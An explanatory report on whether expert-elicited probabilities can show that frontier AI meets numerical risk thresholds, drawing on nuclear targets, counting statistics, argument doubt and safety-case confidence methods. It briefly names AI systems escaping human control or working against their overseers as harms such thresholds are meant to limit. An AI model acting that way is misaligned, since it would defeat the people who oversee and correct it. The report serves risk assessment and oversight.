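# Whether elicited probabilities can demonstrate compliance with quantitative AI risk thresholds

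## Risk thresholds and what it would mean to meet one

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity, usually per year. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits for decades. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, expects the risk of an accident at a new plant killing any given person outside the site to be below one in ten thousand per year. Some researchers now propose similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They want to limit the risk of large harms, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a system escaping human control.

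There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate their probability, so any figure must rest largely on elicited probabilities, which come from asking people for their judgement. Whether these can show that an AI system meets a threshold depends on how good the judgements are, what exactly the threshold limits, and what would count as showing that a system meets it. The last two are less settled than one might assume from the precise numbers.

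### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, build a risk threshold from a likelihood and a severity. One of their templates is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Severity can be a number of deaths, a sum of money or an event, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon. Likelihood can come from historical data, models or expert judgement.

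A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, whatever the likelihood of harm. A company might decide that any model able to talk an amateur through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. Testers can check for that ability without estimating how many people would try, how many would succeed, or how many deaths would result. Koessler and colleagues point out that capabilities are a worse guide to danger than risk itself, but much easier to evaluate.

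Companies have mostly taken the easier route of setting thresholds for capabilities instead of risk. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found capability thresholds used in place of likelihood and severity in most cases. The industry's own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), says that if a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must decide whether its safeguards make deployment or further training acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each capability threshold in one company's framework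 as an implicit risk tolerance and marks the company down for never stating the probability and severity of harm it would accept.

A capability threshold still depends on a probability, even if only implicitly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. They add a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the success rate of safeguards. Once a developer fixes any two of the three, the third follows from a risk model, which breaks a path to harm into steps and gives each a probability or quantity. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate these values. A survey might ask which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by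 ten percentage points. A developer that uses only capability thresholds therefore still depends on somebody's judgement of how capability turns into harm, though it may not have written that judgement down.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set explicit risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. An explicit risk threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its own estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, and a risk threshold gives the company a reason to produce an artificially low estimate.

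### The numbers in circulation

One in ten thousand per year has two separate homes in nuclear regulation, and it limits a different thing in each.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its targets in pairs, with a basic safety level that a new facility should at least meet and a stricter objective that reflects modern standards. For the death of a person off the site from an accident, ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) gives 1 in 10,000 per year and 1 in a million per year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the pair is 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. The practice goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk (HSE 1992). The targets are for inspectors and are not legal limits, and an operator may argue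 its case in other terms. British law also requires an operator that meets the targets to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The American benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core, an accident that need not kill anyone, is one in ten thousand per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1986 safety goal policy did not include this number. According to a staff paper, NRC (1997), one commissioner suggested it in separate views attached to the policy, and the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed it the following year as a subsidiary objective. Another NRC paper records the position that safety goals are for generic use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". In 2000 the NRC commissioners rejected a staff proposal to make the prevention of core damage a safety goal in its own right.

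A few risk thresholds are specific to AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million per year or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They give this figure in a sketch, and do not claim that a real argument built on the sketch would be sound. Campos and colleagues give a threshold of "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That probability is a million times higher than Buhl's, for a harm that may or may not be far smaller, depending on the infrastructure.

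*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of risk thresholds, labelled as illustrative. The thresholds are one in 100,000 for biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation and for discrimination, and one in 1,000 for economic shock and for concentration of power. None has a time period.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his textbook on AI, has suggested that humanity would accept an extinction risk of around one in 100 million per year as reasonable, PC Gamer reported. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which was not written about AI, supports a much stricter limit. It starts from British radiation policy, under which a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than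 five, so the same policy scales to one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year for killing everyone, and the paper argues that the acceptable bound should be far lower still. The two proposals differ by a factor of at least ten million. Measurement could not settle this difference, because it comes from different views about how much risk people may impose on others.

On the published evidence, nobody has proposed one in 10,000 per year as the limit for an AI catastrophe. Papers on frontier AI cite the figure only as an example from other industries. Wasil and colleagues cite the core-damage benchmark as a precedent, but their own one in 10,000 covers misinformation and discrimination and is not an annual figure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas.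 She offers the benchmark as a model for the project's safety arguments but leaves the project's board to choose the number for AI. Koessler and colleagues, and later Ziosi and colleagues, quote the British figure to show what other industries do.

Writers on AI risk who borrow the nuclear benchmark have also described it imprecisely. Wasil and colleagues and Hastings-Woodhouse write that reactor designs must show a core-damage frequency below the benchmark, whereas the NRC's staff papers treat it as a subsidiary objective. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's example of an accepted nuclear risk as one meltdown in a million years, which is a hundred times stricter than the benchmark. Applying one in ten thousand to AI disasters with thousands of deaths would allow ten times the risk that ONR's basic safety level allows for accidents with a hundred. The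 figure is still useful for testing evidence because it is lenient, and a method that cannot show that a risk is below one in ten thousand cannot show that it is below one in ten million either.

### What counting would take

Suppose that catastrophes befall a certain kind of AI system independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per system-year, where a system-year is one system in use for one year. The probability of seeing none in T system-years is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. To exclude a rate of λ₀ or higher with 95% confidence, observers must watch for so long that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were λ₀:

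e<sup>−λ₀T</sup> ≤ 0.05, and therefore T ≥ ln(20) / λ₀ ≈ 3 / λ₀

If λ₀ is one in ten thousand, T is 29,957 system-years. A single catastrophe in the record would raise T to about 47,000.

Real operating experience falls far short of what is needed. If a hundred comparable systems ran for three years without a catastrophe, that would be 300 system-years. By the same formula, this would exclude only rates above about one in a hundred per year, which is a hundred times the limit.

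| Limit | Harm | Origin | Clean record needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 per year | Damage to critical infrastructure | Example for AI, Campos and colleagues | about 28 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage | Nuclear, NRC | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million per year | Death of a person off the site | Nuclear, ONR | 30,000 and 3 million years |
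| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year | 100 or more deaths | Nuclear, ONR | 300,000 and 30 million years |
| 1 in 10 million per year | 1,000 or more deaths | Sketch for AI, Buhl and colleagues | 30 million years |
| 1 in 100 million per year | Human extinction | Proposed for AI by Russell, PC Gamer | 300 million years |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, no period | Eight categories of harm | Illustration for AI, Wasil and colleagues | cannot be computed |

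The extinction row is included for completeness, since nobody could ever record the event. Only the 10% limit is loose enough to test against experience within a human lifetime, and even that test would take longer than any model stays in commercial use.

The system-years also have to be comparable, which is hard to achieve with AI because developers often replace their models with ones that have new abilities and safeguards. Counting years of safe use of an old model towards a new one still requires expert judgement that the two carry the same risk.

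Nuclear engineers face a similar problem. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) acknowledges that rare, severe accidents usually come with limited historical experience and more uncertainty. Because parts such as valves and pumps fail often enough to count, engineers can partly get around this with probabilistic risk assessment, which computes accident frequencies from the failure rates of parts and steps.

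ONR does not, however, apply its numerical framework to deliberate attacks. It judges security qualitatively because an "intelligent adversary" acts in a planned way that does not lend itself to numerical estimation as many safety problems do. Much of what people want AI thresholds to limit also involves an intelligent adversary, such as attacks with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and perhaps an AI system working against its overseers. The nuclear numbers that AI researchers quote are therefore a weaker precedent than they appear to be.

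### Frequency and degree of belief

The 30,000-year calculation treats probability as a long-run frequency, the share of comparable system-years in which the event happens. An elicited probability is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. It does not require repeated trials, so an expert can assign a probability of one in ten thousand to a one-time event, such as a particular model causing a catastrophe next year.

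The wording of existing thresholds leaves it unclear whether they limit a frequency or a probability. ONR states some of its targets as a predicted frequency per year and others as a risk. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 plane-years. With large fleets of similar aircraft, that limit is a frequency. The AI examples use the words "probability" or "chance". Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, which could mean either.

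If the threshold limits a frequency, whether a system meets it is a matter of fact, and every expert could be wrong about it. The difficulty is choosing the class of systems over which to measure the frequency. A new model could be counted among all language models or among the few that can plan a cyberattack unaided, and the frequency may differ greatly between the two classes.

If the threshold limits a degree of belief, there is always a value to compare with it, but that value depends on whose belief is used. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at one in 100,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000. If the threshold lies between the two, the system meets it on the first estimate but not on the second. A regulator would have to specify whose estimate counts, or what procedure produces it, and a developer could then comply by persuading the experts without changing the system.

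Evidence can bring beliefs closer to the true frequency, but its effect is weak at rates this low. Suppose an expert thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 per system-year, then observes 300 system-years with no catastrophe. The chance of that outcome is 74% under the higher rate and 97% under the lower. The expert should therefore move from even odds to about 57 to 43 in favour of the lower rate, which means nearly all of the final opinion still comes from the prior.

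It is more sensible to read a threshold as a limit on how often catastrophes happen, because the public has an interest in that and hardly any in what a panel believed beforehand. An elicited probability is then an estimate of frequency, and the check on it is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If things to which an expert gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, the expert's probabilities can stand in for frequencies at that level. Checking this directly at one in ten thousand would, by the earlier arithmetic, take some 30,000 independent forecasts at that level, with none of the events occurring, to exclude with 95% confidence that such events are more common than the expert says. In practice, anyone who relies on the expert must assume that good calibration on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events.

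Regulators and companies have to make decisions under uncertainty, whether or not there are events to count, and the best available degree of belief is the right input to those decisions. This supports asking experts for probabilities, but it does not follow that a belief below the limit demonstrates compliance with the limit. The advice from Koessler and colleagues that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them is consistent with this distinction.

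### What "demonstrate" demands

In other industries, the standard way to demonstrate this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, such as keeping risk below a threshold; arguments that the developer has met them; evidence for the arguments; and the scope within which the case holds. Readers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. An elicited probability must therefore meet four requirements if it is to show that risk is below a threshold.

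The claim has to specify an event, a period and a system. Buhl and colleagues' sketch does this fairly well, with 1,000 deaths, one year, and a model whose access and safeguards are described. The table from Wasil and colleagues doesn't define the period or the event clearly enough. A risk of one in 100,000 over a single year is ten times the annual risk of one in 100,000 over a decade, and people could disagree about whether something was a "major global security risk" even after it had happened. The claim also has to make clear whether the limit covers one system or many. Campos and colleagues mean their tolerance to cover the aggregate risk that society accepts from AI systems, whereas Buhl and colleagues' limit applies to one system. Twenty systems, each just inside a limit of one in 10,000 per year, would together carry an annual risk of about one in 500.

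A limit on the increase in risk also needs a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use various baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models, so each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk grows.

Other people have to be able to check the method. For an elicited figure, they need to know who the experts were, what the organisers asked, what evidence the experts had seen and how the organisers combined the answers. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure for questioning experts, recording their uncertainty and combining their answers, largely to make such checks possible. A second team can repeat the written procedure with different experts and see whether it gets a similar number. Developers have an incentive to produce low estimates, so a developer's bare report that its advisers think the risk is small would be weak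 evidence. Buhl and colleagues describe independent review of the whole case before it reaches decision-makers.

The method also needs a known error rate, meaning how often it would pass a system that is over the limit. Counting provides one, since the 30,000-year test would pass a system exactly at the limit one time in twenty, and a worse system less often. An expert panel has no known error rate unless someone has scored its past answers to sufficiently similar questions against outcomes.

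Stating confidence in the conclusion instead is not easy. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in the main claim of an argument that a model lacked the ability to do serious harm through cyber misuse. They found this difficult, although the attempt can improve the safety case.

The last requirement, and the most widely shared of the four, is that the developer bears the burden of proof. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a survey of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk and that developers must demonstrate suitable safety. ONR puts the burden on the operator, and Russell wants the same for AI, as do Wasil and colleagues. In practice, the burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is weak. If experts disagree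 by a factor of a hundred, or nobody knows how often their procedure errs, the developer has not shown that the system meets the threshold, even if the system is safe. A clean record so far does not make up for missing evidence. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that the absence of an earlier catastrophe did not guarantee a safe next flight unless engineers completely understood the danger.

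A strict burden of proof combined with a very low risk limit could amount to a ban if no obtainable evidence would be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that consequence. She wants the project held to the standard, doubts that anyone can write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before developers can train them, and concludes that pauses in development are likely to be necessary.

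## How doubt about a safety argument limits the risk it can support

A developer has no record of catastrophes to count, so it can reach a figure such as one in 100,000 per year only by argument. The argument may rely on a risk model, capability tests or the reasoning of an expert panel, and any of these can contain a mistake. Argument doubt, the probability that the argument behind a risk estimate is wrong, can matter more than the estimate itself at the low probabilities set by risk thresholds.

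### The risk if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for asteroid impacts and particle-physics experiments. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A regulator needs P(X), which also covers the case where the argument is unsound:

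P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so any disagreement is about the values to put into it. Suppose a developer claims an annual risk of one in 100,000. Reviewers have 99% trust in the argument, and they think the annual risk would be 1% if it were wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

That is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is eleven times the claimed risk and exceeds a threshold of one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Claiming a lower risk would hardly help, because P(X) would still be one in 10,000 even if catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument was sound. To get well below the threshold, the developer has to make the argument more trustworthy or show that the danger would be small if the argument failed.

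The table shows how the two trade off, for a claimed risk of one in 100,000 and a limit of one in 10,000.

| Doubt about the argument | Highest annual risk, if the argument is wrong, that still meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 5% | 1 in 550 |
| 1% | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 0.009% | certainty |

When an argument claims that a risk is tiny, doubt about the argument pushes the total risk up, because almost any other value is higher, as Ord and colleagues point out. With an estimate of 50%, doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel. An AI developer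 cannot give this answer if its own risk model describes a mechanism for the harm.

How far the formula applies to elicited probabilities depends on what the organisers ask experts to estimate. An expert who gives an all-things-considered probability of catastrophe should already have allowed for mistakes in their own reasoning, so applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. An expert who fills in the steps of a risk model has not made this allowance, so the result holds only if the model is right, including its list of scenarios.

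Even an all-things-considered estimate must be consistent with the estimator's doubt about their own reasoning. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000, and admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong, must also believe that the risk is at most one in 1,000 if it is wrong. If they have no grounds for that belief, they probably gave P(X|A), the risk if their reasoning is right, without noticing.

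### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use data on scientific errors to estimate P(not A). In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, and suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable figure.

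A safety argument can fail even when its arithmetic is right. "Probing the Improbable" splits A, the event that the argument is sound, into an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it and a correct calculation, so that P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation). The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Arguments about frontier AI are more exposed to failure because no theory comparable to nuclear physics predicts what a new AI system will be able to do.

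The chance of an error also grows with the length of an argument. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper limit on the annual risk.

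The accelerator's safety assessment did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the assessment's conclusion still held. The episode supports both the view that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments and the view that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

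Claims about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a later accelerator near Geneva, went further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the LHC, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. The number may follow from the physics if the physics is right, but the chance that some assumption is wrong must be many orders of magnitude larger.

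None of these error rates comes from AI safety cases, which are too new to have a track record. The probability that a safety argument is flawed therefore has to be elicited from experts too. An estimate of 1% looks optimistic for a young field, given the error rates Ord and colleagues found in older ones.

### A bound that assumes the worst

Some engineers who assess safety-critical software have dealt with the same problem by leaving a margin. An assessor who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below one in 100,000 might claim only that it is below one in 1,000, and treat that claim as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows when this is justified.

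They assume that the expert will state only one belief, which is that the failure probability is at most y, with doubt x. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. The most pessimistic puts all of the confidence, 1 − x, exactly at y and all of the doubt at a failure probability of 1. The expert's overall probability of failure can then be no higher than

y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is Ord's formula with the assumption that catastrophe is certain if the argument is wrong. If y is one in 100,000, meeting a threshold of one in 10,000 requires x to be at most about 9 in 100,000, which means at least 99.991% confidence in the claim. Because x and y play identical roles, the bound can never be lower than x, the doubt. If an expert panel is 99% confident in a claim, the bound is at least one in 100, however small the claimed risk. Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound too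 conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

A failed argument does not make catastrophe certain, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, replace the probability of 1 assumed when the argument fails with a worst-case value that the assessor finds believable. In their example, the claimed risk is one in a billion per use, confidence in the claim is 99%, and the worst case is one in 1,000. The bound is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks his audience to imagine that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of up to about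 one in 1,000.

The reply is persuasive for AI. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model cannot help with cyberattacks, a catastrophe still requires a capable group that wants to cause one, uses this model to do it and gets past the victims' defences. An annual risk of 100% after such a mistake is not credible, and even 1% may be too high.

Still, a lower value for P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, needs its own support. Ord and colleagues, discussing the LHC, observe that few people would claim to have much idea what this probability is. They calculate that if society would accept, for illustration, 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report had a one in 10,000 chance of error, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. Their caution is harder to dismiss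 for AI than for black holes, which most physicists considered harmless, because the value for AI depends on attackers' intentions and on abilities that the failed argument had ruled out.

One way to support it is a separate fall-back argument for a more modest level of safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, show that even a modest fall-back improves the bound during early operation. Suppose that the main argument supports an annual risk of one in 100,000 with 99% confidence, and that a fall-back would limit the risk to one in 1,000 if the main argument failed. The total is then about 2 in 100,000, which is well within the threshold. But the fall-back can fail too. If we have 99% confidence in it and assume the worst case when both arguments fail, the total rises to 1.2 in 10,000. The fall-back makes the worst case matter less, but somebody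 still has to judge how bad it could be.

A short record of safe operation can also support a much stronger claim. A system that has worked for a while cannot be one that always fails, so the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate just low enough for no failure to have occurred yet. In a table from the 2011 paper, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands (occasions when it has to work). Before any operation, the expert can claim only a failure rate of one in 95, but after 50 demands without a failure, this improves to about one in 1,750.

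If one system-year counts as a demand, the same formula applies to AI. An expert with 99% confidence that the annual risk is below one in 100,000 could claim a risk of one in 10,000 after about 41 system-years without a catastrophe. Supporting that claim from the operating record alone would take 30,000 system-years. The expert needs fewer because the safety argument already supports a low risk, so the record only has to make it unlikely that the argument was badly wrong. With only 80% confidence, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini put the requirement at about 1,000 demands.

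This is the most promising way around the bound, but it has limits. The developer must first justify the 99%. As with counting alone, the years must also be comparable, even though attackers learn over time. The evidence arrives only after release, and while it accumulates the public is exposed to a risk that the developer has bounded only at about one in 100. A regulator could reasonably allow a small, closely monitored deployment on these terms, but the developer would not have shown beforehand that the system met the threshold.

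The record can never lower the claim below y unless the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Doing so might be justified for very simple software, but it is much harder to justify for a general-purpose model that strangers can prompt in any way they like.

### Seven components of a cyber safety case

So far this section has treated a safety argument as a single unit with a single doubt, but real safety cases have many parts. Barrett and colleagues tried to add up the doubts in one part of a hypothetical cyber-misuse case, using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases.

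The part concerned a promise that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This rested on three claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within another five, and the system would be offline one day after that. Each claim had its own evidence and a side-claim that the evidence was relevant, for example that a successful drill resembled a real emergency. A final side-claim was that the three activities would follow one another without delay. All seven components had to be right.

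Barrett and colleagues combined the confidence in them in two ways:

- The sum of doubts method adds the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. The chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed this sum, whether or not the components are independent.
- The product method multiplies the confidences, which is exact if the components are independent.

Barrett and colleagues chose confidences for illustration, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. The product method gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day promise. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave no confidence at all. To reach a target of 95% with the doubt shared equally, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% confidence under either method, since seven doubts of 0.71% add up to 5% and 0.9927<sup>7</sup> is 0.95. Barrett and colleagues thought this extremely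 difficult to achieve for any of the components, and the seven are part of a much larger case.

A risk threshold can require far more than 95% confidence. If catastrophe were certain whenever the argument failed, total doubt could not exceed one in 10,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000 for each of the seven components. The two methods give almost the same result at this level. Somebody would have to be 99.9986% sure, for example, that a drill resembled a real emergency. People do not have evidence that can distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99.999% on such matters. A case with 100 components could allow a doubt of only one in a million for each.

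The calculation has the same weakness as the worst-case bound, because missing the seven-day deadline would not in itself be a catastrophe. The developer might take the system offline on the ninth day, before any harm occurs. The earlier table shows that, with 5% doubt, a claimed risk of one in 100,000 still meets the threshold if the annual risk when the argument fails is below one in 550. So 95% confidence could be enough, but only with good evidence about the consequences of failure, which the seven components do not provide.

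Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give lower confidence with every part added to a safety case, almost regardless of how the parts fit together, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. In their new method, the formula depends on how the parts support the whole. If each part deals with a separate group of hazards, for example, overall confidence is an average weighted by the importance of each group.

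Switching from the product method to averaging helps less than it might seem to. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example, they found that each activity depended on the success of the one before, and that the product method was exactly right for it. The confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for detection, revision and removal multiply to 21.8%. Where averaging does apply, seven equally important parts would each need a doubt of one in 10,000 instead of 1.4 in 100,000. That allows seven times as much doubt in each part, but it is still far less than anyone could demonstrate.

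### Independent lines of argument

Doubt shrinks quickly when several arguments would each be enough to support the same conclusion. If two such arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their doubts. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%, so the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. By the same rule, two arguments with 1% doubt each would reach one in 10,000, and three would reach one in a million, without any expert having to claim more than 99% confidence in any one argument.

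The black-hole safety analysis for the LHC combined three arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. The first was that several physical theories imply that any black hole would decay at once. If that was wrong, the second was that a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged ones to be harmless. If that was wrong too, the third was that a black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised the combination as significantly stronger than any of its parts, but wanted further work on the chance that all three were flawed.

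Nuclear engineers have used a second line of defence to reduce the reliability required of the first. Regulators of the Sizewell B reactor originally wanted its protection software to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. Extensive testing later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. Testing to this level is feasible because 4,602 representative demands without a failure are enough to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000.

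All of this depends on the two checks on the program being independent, which needs its own argument. When Bloomfield and Rushby allow only 90% confidence that the checks are sufficiently diverse and independent, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone provided. Their formula is overly conservative here, because even two arguments that overlap completely provide as much confidence together as the better one does alone.

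Even under more favorable assumptions, combining arguments can fail to meet the target of one in 10,000. Take two arguments with 1% doubt each, and suppose there is a 10% chance that any flaw that defeats one also defeats the other. The combined doubt is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 1,000, roughly eleven times the target. Adding a third argument with the same chance of overlap barely changes this, since nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the overlap. To reduce the combined doubt of three arguments to one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 99% confidence that the arguments were not all open to the same mistake.

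Physicists could make a fair case that their safety arguments are independent, because the decay of black holes and the survival of dense stars involve largely different physics and different observations. A developer would find it harder to make that case for tests of a model's abilities, tests of its safeguards and an expert panel's estimate of the remaining risk. The panel has probably read the test results, the same company may have run both sets of tests, and all three could depend on the assumption that the model showed its full abilities when tested. Barrett and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their small example, where detection, revision and removal might share a budget, a team and the same research.

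Software engineering experiments give further reason for caution, because they have shown that engineers cannot trust separately developed versions of a program to fail independently. A second version may still improve reliability. Researchers could measure this by running the programs and counting how often they failed together. Nobody has a comparable record of AI safety arguments, so experts would also have to judge how independent the arguments are.

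Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, that analysts try different theories and models, and that a red team argue that the danger is real while a blue team makes an objective assessment. These steps should reduce doubt about a safety argument, but developers can't measure the reduction and have to rely on judgment to estimate it.

### Putting the probability inside the claim

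Another option is to make the probability part of the safety case's claim, so that the evidence and the steps of the argument have to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal assessment. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of a claim to have 95% confidence that a system's reliability exceeds 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues used what Bloomfield and Rushby call external assessment, asking how confident they were in the unconditional claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For an internal assessment of AI, they suggest a claim that the probability of cyber harm above a certain number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage.

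The unconditional version of the claim requires monitoring to detect every new kind of attack within a day, so a single miss makes it false. Under the probabilistic version, the developer can estimate that monitoring misses, for example, one attack in ten, and calculate how much harm the missed attacks would do. The developer could include most of the seven doubts from the cyber exercise in the calculation in the same way, so that a failure on one day would add to the estimated risk without defeating the whole case.

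The estimates can still be wrong. If the developer claims an annual risk below one in 100,000, someone has to judge how likely it is that monitoring misses one attack in ten and that the model includes the attacks that matter. Doubt about these assumptions is the x in x + y − xy. Bloomfield and Rushby account for it in a formula they call the chain of confidence, which is Ord's formula in different notation. They also say that external assessment seems redundant for a claim that already states its own confidence, such as the 95% example. Ord and colleagues argue more persuasively that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but not fully for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take another argument at a higher level.

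A threshold that specifies a probability needs an internal claim, because "no unacceptable risk" cannot be compared with one in 10,000. A good internal claim might also reduce doubt about the argument from tens of percent to a few percent by removing the need for perfect safeguards. It cannot reduce that doubt to 9 in 100,000, so the developer would still need evidence about how bad things could get if the estimates were wrong.

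Specialists have been wary of using numerical confidence in this way. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 such methods and found that they could produce implausible results. With one method, cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids such results because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a separate check for logical soundness.

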